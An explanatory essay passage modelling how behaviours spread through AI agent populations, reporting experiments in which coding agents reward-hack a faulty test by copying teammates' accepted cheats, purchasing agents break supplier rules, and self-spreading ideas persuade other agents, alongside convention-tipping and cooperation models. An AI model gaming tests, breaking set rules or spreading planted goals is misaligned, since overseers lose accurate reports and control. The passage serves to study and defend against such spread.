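With *w* = 0.2, roughly the value found in one experiment described below, warnings reduce the share of well-behaved agents needed from 20 to about 4 percent at *R* = 1.25, and from 75 to about 28 percent at *R* = 4.

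Who receives the warning also matters. *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks* compares people who grow cautious when their own contacts fall ill with people who react to the total number of cases. Reacting to contacts can prevent an outbreak, but reacting to the total only makes it smaller, because the total is close to zero and prompts little caution when the first few cases are spreading.

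### A test that no honest agent can pass

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School has tested copying among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, analysis and predictions in writing before running it.

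Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so all correct code failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents got around the tests to make their code pass.

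Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, where an automatic check had labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to make agents cheat. It raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. With three cheats in the record, the rates were 100 and 94 percent. Agents that only followed the majority would have needed more examples, so comparing the spread of cheating to the spread of disease seems apt.

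It also implies a very high *R* for teams with a shared record. In a team of 16, one accepted cheat is visible to 15 teammates. If it raises each one's chance of cheating by 90 percentage points, it causes about 13.5 further cases, and silent honest agents would have to make up 93 percent of the team to stop the spread. Both figures are similar to those for measles, for which King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, give an *R* of 12 to 18 and a herd immunity threshold of around 95 percent.

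Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When that sentence was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out. Immune agents that keep quiet can limit how far a cheat spreads, but they don't stop other agents from starting to cheat on their own.

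The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation but mostly didn't carry over to a new one. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent also cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. Starting new conversations often may therefore limit the spread of cheating a little as recovery limits the spread of a disease, by shortening the time in which each case can cause others.

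### One cheater and 64 honest agents among 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 stabilizing agents (25 percent) that always submitted correct code. In some networks the stabilizing agents stayed silent, and in others they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

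When the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did so three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent cheated in that later round. The number of honest agents was the same in both cases, so the warnings alone cut cheating by 60 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor were also far more likely to cheat, at 44 percent compared with 2 percent of the rest.

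It is much harder to tell what effect the silent honest agents had. Every network contained 64 honest agents, so there is no comparison network without them. Cheating might have risen well above 30 percent in their absence or been about the same. Vaid also didn't vary their share, so the experiment can't locate a threshold.

Honest agents that stayed silent may even have increased cheating. In a separate experiment, no agent cheated when the record was empty, but 14 percent did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Something similar probably happened in the networks. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3 percent of the live agents, yet 11 percent cheated in the first round after its cheat. Most of these early cheaters can't have copied it, but they had been able to see honest code that failed.

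If copying caused all the later growth, cheating multiplied by about 1.4 per round. Without the quarter of agents that were immune, *R* would be about 1.9, and just under half of the agents would have to be silent and honest to stop the spread. These estimates are rough because some of the later cheaters may not have copied anyone either. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

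### Once the system has accepted a cheat

Warnings worked best before anyone in authority had approved the cheat. In one experiment, agents saw the unlabeled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning, 12 did, about a fifth as many, and with two warnings, 2 did.

When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent after the same warning about an unlabeled cheat. Without a warning, about 96 percent copied an accepted cheat in a similar test. So after acceptance, a warning multiplied the chance of copying by about 0.85. Putting both values of *w* into the formula for agents with six neighbors gives these threshold shares:

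| Cases caused by each case (*R*) | Honest agents stay silent | Honest agents warn about an unlabeled cheat | Honest agents warn about an accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 42% |
| 4 | 75% | 28% | 71% |

At *R* = 4, acceptance cancels nearly all the benefit of warning. The real effect is probably worse, because acceptance also makes agents more likely to copy, which raises *R*.

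Copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The first is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that the cheat shows them a method, since it is the only code in the record that passes. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would work better.

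Where a warning appeared also mattered. A warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84 when the cheat was unlabeled. But when an honest agent's refusal appeared only as a note above its own code, in a record that labeled the cheat as accepted, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

A stabilizing agent can post a warning, but it usually can't change what the system accepts. Whoever runs the check decides that, just as only the exchange could pause trading for everyone during the flash crash. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

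### When honest work can pass

Honest agents in Vaid's experiments were at a disadvantage because their code could never pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead studied tasks with correct solutions. They trained small models until the models cheated on an automatic check. They then showed the resulting code to 14 other models as examples of teammates' work that had passed the check on other tasks.

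In their longer experiments, each agent saw examples only from the agent before it, so the original cheater had a direct influence only on the first. Hu and colleagues worked out when cheating should grow along such a chain. Let *x* be the share of cheats among the passing submissions, and suppose the next agent sees *k* of these. While *x* is small, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing one cheat, and *u* the chance that it passes without cheating when it has seen none. The next agent then produces about *k*θ*x* cheats for every *u* honest passes, so the share of cheats is multiplied by

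*R* = *k*θ/*u*

With five examples, θ = 10 percent and *u* = 80 percent, *R* is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If harder tasks reduce *u* to 20 percent, *R* is 2.5 and cheating spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code included comments justifying the cheat. Without those comments, the estimate was below 1. On the full set of tasks, it was below 1 with or without the comments. Cheating grew along the hard-task chains and died out on the full set, which is consistent with these estimates.

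The justifications also became more common and more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent. *R* can therefore rise during an outbreak, as it does when a more infectious variant of a virus displaces an older one. In an example from King and colleagues, two variants with *R* values of 1.1 and 1.2 start out equally common, and after 50 generations the second has nearly 80 times as many cases. A share of honest agents that is large enough to contain an outbreak at first may therefore become too small as the outbreak continues.

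Hu and colleagues then came close to measuring a threshold share. They added correct, passing solutions to the candidate submissions available to each new agent in the Gemini chains. Their formula predicted that cheating would start to die out once these solutions made up about 53 percent of the submissions. Cheating persisted at 36 percent and declined at 53 percent. At 69 percent, all three chains were free of it by the third agent.

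Half is far more than 5 percent, but this honest work had its effect by replacing cheats among the examples, without any warning. In another test, an agent combined the work of one cheating coder and three honest ones. Almost no cheats reached the final version if at least one honest coder's submission had also passed. Honest work without warnings seems to help when other agents can see it succeed. In Vaid's experiments, agents saw it fail, and those that saw only failures cheated more.

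A reviewer can also lower *R*. If it lets through a share *a* of cheats and a share *b* of honest work, *R* is multiplied by *a*/*b*. With *R* at 3.4 and a reviewer that passes 90 percent of honest work, cheating dies out if the reviewer passes fewer than about 26 percent of cheats. Most of the AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested passed fewer than that, although they also rejected some genuine solutions. But the calculation assumes that nobody sees the blocked cheats, and the rejected cheats in Vaid's record were seen. Most of the AI reviewers also let more cheats through when they could see that the automatic check had passed the code.

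### What an immune model is worth

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study copied the cheating. This suggests that running enough agents on a model that doesn't copy cheats could be a simple way to protect a population.

The share of immune agents needed depends on what they do when they find a fault. If they only refuse to exploit it, they count as silent, and at *R* = 4 they would have to make up 75 percent of the population. Reporting the fault in their own submissions may not lower that share, since the refusal note in the record had little effect. If they also post a warning where their neighbors will read it, before the system accepts a cheat, the required share falls to about 28 percent. An owner can probably get an immune agent to post such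 warnings by adding a line to its instructions.

The threshold also assumes that immune agents are scattered at random, but agents that run on the same model are usually clustered. If a company runs all its coding agents on one susceptible model, *R* among those agents is still 4, even if three quarters of the agents elsewhere are immune.

A model that resists copying cheats in one setting may not resist in another. Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of developers. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 85 percent of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in up to 17 percent, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. The two studies tested different versions, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither company's models look reliably safe. GPT-5.5 was also less resistant when it could try again after failing the check, cheating on up to 30 percent of the tasks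 it had failed at first.

A model that rarely copies cheating doesn't necessarily have good values, either. Hu and colleagues note that some models may find a cheat hard to carry out. Vaid considers this explanation unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, because the model identified the faulty test every time.

Models differ in other kinds of rule-breaking too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, with a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. News of what had happened to other agents, such as one that had escaped an audit, was among the pressures that caused large failures. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so an owner who needs immune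 agents has to test them on the intended task.

### Agents that cure others

Some agents not only warn others but also undo the damage. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because each agent that adopts them tries to persuade others. In one setup, agents met in pairs, talked briefly and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability *q*, each carrier passes it to an average of *R* others, where *R* is *q* times the number of agents it meets. The idea spreads if *R* is above 1, that is, if each carrier meets more than 1/*q* others. In this setup *q* was often around 0.55, so two meetings per carrier would have been enough.

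Susceptibility to persuasion again varied by model, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, although Hu and colleagues found it among the models most likely to copy a cheat. Resistance to persuasion and resistance to a bad example therefore seem to be separate. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned most of their messages to two models, so some of the others may be more susceptible than they appeared.

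Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made even susceptible models almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages to defeat it. Adding a warning is easier than switching models, but only an agent's owner can do it.

In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the other one to delete the idea from its files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any warning, removed an idea that the researchers had planted in its own files and alerted the agent it was supposed to persuade. Deletions like these lower *R* by stopping an agent before it can spread the idea to others. In the teams that Xie and colleagues studied, by contrast, agents that had adopted a false claim almost never dropped it.

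If cured agents go on to cure others, a very small minority might be enough to start the process. *Cowpox* (2025) proposes a defense in which a few agents release a cure that spreads through the system. The cure would have to reach agents faster than the idea does. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed conversations between two agents at a time, so their results don't show whether it would.

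## Conventions that a committed minority can hold or overturn

An agent benefits from following a convention only if others follow it too, whereas an agent that copies a cheat can pass the tests whatever its teammates do. On a crowded sidewalk, keeping left works as well as keeping right, as long as everyone does the same. Ye and Zino (2024) use this example in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, and say that such conventions often last a long time and then change quickly. In rural China, footbinding survived for about 250 years after the government first tried to abolish it in 1665, then disappeared within about 30 years.

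### How one name wins

The standard model of how conventions form is the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two names, A and B. Each agent keeps a list that contains one name or both, and the game repeats three steps:

- Two agents meet at random, and one of them says a name from its list, picking at random if it has both.
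- If the other agent has that name too, both delete any other name from their lists.
- If the other agent doesn't have it, that agent adds it.

A name that is slightly more common produces more matches, and each match can remove the competing name from both agents' lists. Starting from an even split, every agent ends up using the same name, even though none of them is trying to make the whole population agree. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population.

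Suppose that everyone uses B except for a share γ of *committed agents*, which always say A. If γ is 5 percent, an ordinary agent will sometimes hear A and add it to its list, but the next name it hears is probably B, so it drops A again. With more committed agents, more of the population has both names at any moment. Agents with both names say A half the time, which spreads it further. The 2011 analysis puts the tipping point at about 9.8 percent, above which B can't survive.

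There is little warning before the population tips, because about 65 percent of it still uses only B just below the tipping point. A chance run of meetings will eventually tip any finite population, but below the tipping point the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

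This differs from the averaging example, in which hostile agents pulled everyone else part of the way towards a false number. Agents can't average two names, so the population either mostly keeps the old one or switches entirely.

### Why people need a larger push

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes 10 groups of 20 participants, who had a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed on one, the researchers' confederates began promoting an alternative. The tipping point was about 25 percent of the group, well above the 10 percent in the naming game.

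Memory probably explains much of the difference. An agent in the naming game forgets a name after a single match on the other one, whereas people remember earlier rounds and may need repeated evidence before they switch. Suppose that each agent uses whichever name it heard more often in its last three meetings. If a share *q* of the population currently says A, the chance of hearing A in at least two of three meetings is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The share saying A then settles where

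*q* = γ + (1 − γ)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

For small γ, this has a solution with *q* only slightly above γ, so A hardly spreads beyond the committed agents. That solution disappears once γ passes 1/9, or 11 percent, and A takes over. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 17 percent if agents remember five meetings and 24 percent if they remember eleven, and the threshold approaches half as memory gets longer.

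The human figure is also approximate, since one more confederate in such a small group changes the share by several percentage points. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites figures from 0.3 percent for some linguistic and social changes to 30 or 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

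### Tipping points among LLM agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues then ran the naming game with language models. In each meeting, two agents chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five meetings, but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger population. In groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters, a single letter became dominant with each of the four models. For three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds.

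Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference at first. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet M won all 40 runs. The preference appeared only once agents had a history, so testing single agents without one would have missed it. After failing to match twice, hearing first Q and then M, an agent chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time.

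The researchers next started each population in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to replace each letter.

| Model | Runs won by M when neither letter had a head start | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
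| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | none | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention seems to depend on two properties of the model. The first is its preference for one letter, which makes the number differ between the two directions. Claude had the weakest preference and needed the same number in both directions, while Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The second is how reluctant agents are to switch at all. Llama 2 agents were so reluctant that almost half the population had to be committed even to the letter they favored before the rest switched to it.

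These are old models, and they weren't all tested under the same conditions. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, and the researchers ran each of their tests three times instead of ten. For the other models, the committed group had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have won with more time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates simple rule-following agents, with committed agents that move around a network by trading places with neighbors. Given enough time, the minority always won in many of the networks, and mobility sped this up more than any other factor.

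### Larger populations leave less to chance

A population of 24 agents is tiny compared with the open internet. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied larger populations by recording how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. They could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model each time. PNAS published the work in 2026.

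The experiments used pairs of words known to reveal social bias in models. Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one or reverse it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

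In small groups, early luck decides many runs, because a word that happens to get a few extra matches soon fills most agents' memories. In larger groups, the luck averages out and the model's bias toward one word decides the outcome. When populations of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63, 72, 98 and 100 percent of runs at four increasing population sizes. The outcome became certain at two agents for one pair of words and at about 10,000 for another.

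A good convention that wins 60 percent of the time in a small test group might always win in a large population, or always lose if the test result was partly luck. A developer who sees only the test result might wrongly conclude that the two options are nearly equal.

Population size also affects the threshold for a committed minority. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that as populations grow, the required share may rise or fall at first, but then approaches a fixed value for each model and pair of words. A minority can therefore still succeed in a large population, but it needs more agents. If the threshold levels off at 10 percent, for example, a population of a million would need about 100,000 committed agents.

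### When agents follow the majority against their own lean

Agents on a shared platform may see what everyone is doing, not just what one partner says. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" to "cats" against "dogs". In each step, one agent received a list of every other agent's current opinion and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory and didn't see its own earlier answer.

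Let *m* be the lead of opinion A, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chose A fitted the same formula for almost every model and pair:

*P* = ½ (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply an agent responds to the majority, and *h* measures the model's own bias, which is positive if it favors A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field.

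If conformity is strong enough compared with the lean, a population that starts out mostly supporting B can stay there even though every agent would lean towards A in a balanced group. This requires β above 1 and a lean smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started populations on the wrong side, the formula correctly separated the pairs for which the population stayed there from those for which it recovered.

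They call a stuck population misaligned because its opinion contradicts the model's own leaning, not because the opinion is harmful. Many of the pairs are matters of taste or ordinary political dispute. The agents' only task was to pick a label. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs across the boundary but didn't change the shape of the curve.

Committed agents can also change a population's opinion in a way that lasts after they leave. In one test, 35 committed agents joined 50 ordinary ones, making up 41 percent of the total. The ordinary agents adopted the committed agents' opinion on how to classify gender and kept it after the committed agents had gone. When the topic was energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias towards renewables was too strong. In some cases, fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change a population's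 opinion permanently.

A convention, good or bad, may hold without its promoters. For stabilizing agents, this is a major difference from traffic, where waves on the ring road started to return once the controlled car stopped smoothing them.

### Which side needs fewer agents

The mathematics makes no distinction between a good minority and a harmful one. It is possible to compare their thresholds by adding a committed share γ to the conformity formula. If the committed agents support A, the lead that everyone sees settles where

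*m* = (1 − γ) tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + γ

The threshold is the share at which the solution with B in the majority disappears. The table gives results for β = 2. Every row except the first includes a lean towards the good convention.

| Lean towards the good convention (*h*) | Committed share that replaces a bad convention with the good one | Committed share that replaces the good convention with a bad one |
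|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 28.4% |
| 0.3 | none needed | 35.0% |

So the side the model favors has the lower threshold, and a fairly small lean makes a large difference. A well-behaved 5 percent could replace a bad convention if the lean were 0.2, but not if it were 0.1. If the model leaned towards the bad convention, the two columns would swap, and a harmful 5 percent could overturn the good convention at a lean of 0.2.

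Stronger conformity raises both thresholds, making any established convention harder to replace. With β at 3 and a lean of 0.1, replacing the bad convention takes a committed minority of 18.6 percent, and replacing the good one takes 30.1 percent. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, although the effect was pronounced in only one of three families. In larger groups, conformity stayed the same or rose, while the lean tended to shrink. If that pattern continues, establishing a good convention early may matter more than having agents available to correct a bad one later.

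A model won't necessarily lean towards the safer option. The lean between Q and M had no obvious reason, and other leans can be far stronger. *Indirect tipping* measured the thresholds for switching between eight words for emotions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 percent could replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse took more than 63 percent. Between "joy" and "anger", the thresholds were 21 and 29 percent. Populations switched from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could bring "trust" back. A developer who can choose between equally safe conventions should probably pick the one that large test populations adopt most readily.

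Stabilizing agents that refuse to change give a good convention only a little extra protection. With β = 2 and no lean, hostile agents need a share of 15.9 percent to overturn the good convention. If 5 percent of the population is committed to keeping it, the hostile agents need 17.1 percent. The defenders add little because the agents they replace were already following the good convention before the attack. Those agents would have been among the last to switch, and only a few of them would have switched before the tipping point.

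Stabilizing agents can matter more after an attack. With a lean of 0.2, a population that hostile agents have tipped into a bad convention will keep it after the hostile agents leave. A committed 5 percent is then enough to restore the good convention, because the threshold is 3.9 percent. This works only if the hostile agents leave and the stabilizing agents keep to the good convention rather than switching with everyone else, as the newer models did in the simulated markets.

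Either side can also gain influence by talking more. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a committed group of highly active agents needed about a tenth as many members as one chosen at random. They also found that divisions into partisan communities made an established consensus harder to overturn. In the experiments with opinion lists, agents likewise respond to the majority they see, so a minority that posts far more than its share can look much larger than it is. Limiting how much each agent may post would reduce this advantage for both sides.

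### Reaching a convention through another one

The threshold for replacing one convention directly with another can be misleading if a third convention is available. Suppose that replacing A with B takes a committed group of 60 percent of the population, but replacing A with C takes 20 percent and replacing C with B takes 25 percent. A committed group of 25 percent could replace A with B by promoting C until everyone had adopted it and then promoting B.

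Flint and colleagues searched for such routes in populations of four models. Some routes avoided the need for a majority, and others made an otherwise impossible change possible, but most did not help. If different groups carry out the two steps, the sizes of both groups count, and fewer than 10 percent of routes through one intermediate word had a lower total than the direct change. The useful routes tended to run through the same few words, so someone defending a population could watch for a sudden rise in the use of one of those words, even if the word is harmless.

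A third convention may help a committed minority overturn the established one without taking over itself. In populations of a Qwen model where "surprise" was also available, the minority had to be 17 percent of the agents to replace "sadness" with "fear" directly. A minority of 14 percent succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise", which weakened "sadness", and then switching to "fear". The population stayed with "sadness" if the minority switched too early and settled on "surprise" if it switched too late.

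Well-behaved agents could use the same method to move a population away from a harmful convention that they are too few to replace directly. But agents following a local rule would have to time the switch correctly without seeing the whole population. Switching offered an opportunity to gain in fewer than one in five changes of convention. In three of the four models, about 40 to 50 percent of those opportunities carried a risk that the intermediate convention would become entrenched if the group promoted it for too long. Removing it could then take a larger committed group than removing the original convention would have.

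## Social dilemmas: when cooperators are copied and when they are exploited

An agent gains from joining a convention once enough others have joined. In a social dilemma, an agent gains by behaving badly no matter how many others behave well, even though they would all be better off if everyone cooperated. The fishing boats that ignored the whale warning came home with a full catch, and would have done so whether ninety other boats had turned back or none.

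A stop-and-go wave differs from a social dilemma because no driver gains from it. The stabilizing car may lose some time by smoothing the wave, but the drivers behind it benefit without giving anything up. In a social dilemma, the stabilizing agents have to get others to give up something they could keep.

AI systems already face such dilemmas. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally took some of them down. A crawler that slowed down alone would have collected less data and probably would not have saved the site.

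### Why no share is enough in a single round

The simplest model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose a share γ of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random for a single round. The average payoffs are

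cooperator: 3γ

defector: 5γ + 1 × (1 − γ) = 1 + 4γ

Defecting scores 1 + γ points more than cooperating, where γ is the share of agents that cooperate. The advantage is 1.05 points when 5 percent cooperate and 1.95 points when 95 percent do. Adding unconditional cooperators therefore increases the advantage of defecting, and there is no threshold share above which cooperating scores higher.

This result depends on random pairing. Cooperators who meet one another in 80 percent of their rounds average 2.4 points, while defectors who meet cooperators in 20 percent of theirs average 1.8. Cooperators can therefore do better than defectors even in single rounds if they can choose their partners.

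### When the same partners meet again

Agents that meet repeatedly can also make their cooperation conditional. The best-known rule for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It is a local rule because it uses only that move.

Suppose that after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another with the same partner, so a pair plays ten rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators each earn 3 points per round, or 30 in total on average. When a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 14 in total, while the cooperator earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9 in total. Two defectors each earn 1 point per round, or 10 in total.

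| Average total points for | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional cooperator | 30 | 9 |
| A defector | 14 | 10 |

With random pairing and a share γ of conditional cooperators, their average is 30γ + 9(1 − γ), and the defectors' average is 14γ + 10(1 − γ). Conditional cooperators earn more if

9 + 21γ > 10 + 4γ

which means γ > 1/17, or about 5.9 percent.

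The threshold is so low because a conditional cooperator loses only 1 point to each defector, in the first round, but gains 16 from each meeting with another conditional cooperator, so one such meeting makes up for 16 with defectors. The traffic threshold, 1/(*J* + 1), has the same form because one stabilizing car makes up for *J* human drivers. Both thresholds are near 5 percent only by coincidence. The traffic figure depends on how drivers and controllers respond to a wobble, while the threshold here depends on the payoffs and on how long partners stay together. With a 0.8 chance of another round, it is 14 percent, and with a 0.7 chance it is 27 percent. At 0.5 or below, conditional cooperators never earn more than defectors.

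The analysis goes back to Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), which combined a mathematical model with a computer tournament between strategies. They concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can start in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. Even fewer conditional cooperators are enough if they tend to meet one another. In a population made up almost entirely of defectors, who earn about 10 points each, conditional cooperators do better once 1 in 21 of their meetings is with another conditional cooperator. Their share of the whole population could then be much smaller than 1 in 21.

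With repetition, the best reply to a conditional cooperator is to cooperate, while the best reply to a defector is still to defect. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. A stag hunt has a tipping point, like the conventions that a committed minority can overturn.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation more profitable, but the share of cooperators grows only if other agents, or their owners, notice this and switch. The agents also have to recognize one another. If an agent can return under a new name, it effectively plays a series of single rounds, and no share of cooperators is large enough to make cooperation more profitable.

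In larger groups, an agent can't direct its response at one defector. If one of 64 agents overuses a shared resource and a conditional cooperator responds by overusing it too, this harms the other 62 agents as well as the defector.

### Cooperators who never give up

A committed cooperator keeps cooperating even when it loses by doing so. Others have an incentive to exploit it, but they may copy it if payoffs have little influence on their choices. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, calculated how many committed cooperators are needed for cooperation to spread.

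In his model, ordinary agents occasionally adopt the behavior of another agent. The chance of choosing a particular agent to copy is proportional to

1 − *s* + *s* × (that agent's average payoff)

where *s* is the strength of selection. At *s* = 0, agents copy at random, and at *s* = 1 the chance depends entirely on payoffs. Masuda's game gives 1 point for mutual cooperation, *T* points for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. If there are *y* committed cooperators for each ordinary agent, all the ordinary agents end up cooperating when

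*T* ≤ 1 + *y*/*s*

With *T* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.1, this takes 5 committed cooperators for every 100 ordinary agents, or 4.8 percent of the whole population. This result requires weak selection. The table compares Masuda's game with the dilemma above, played in single rounds under the same copying rule.

| Strength of selection (*s*) | Committed share needed in Masuda's game (*T* = 1.5) | Committed share needed with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
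|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 1/3 | 14% | 29% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% |

When agents copy almost at random, the committed cooperators win because others copy them but they never switch. As agents give more weight to payoffs, the advantage of defecting makes defectors more likely to be copied. Masuda cites an experiment in which people failed to imitate the most successful player about 30 percent of the time, which suggests that payoffs have a fairly weak influence on whom people copy. Payoffs would probably have more influence if an owner picked AI agents by comparing their earnings.

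Committed cooperators also have to stay in the population to keep cooperation stable. In this model, once they leave, a few defectors are enough to start a return to defection, because defectors still earn more.

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) compared three games under a different copying rule. In simulations with 10,000 agents, the stag hunt had a sharp tipping point at about 15 percent committed cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding committed cooperators had little effect. In hawk–dove, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. Adding committed cooperators to this game made the other agents cooperate less, because defectors had more agents to exploit.

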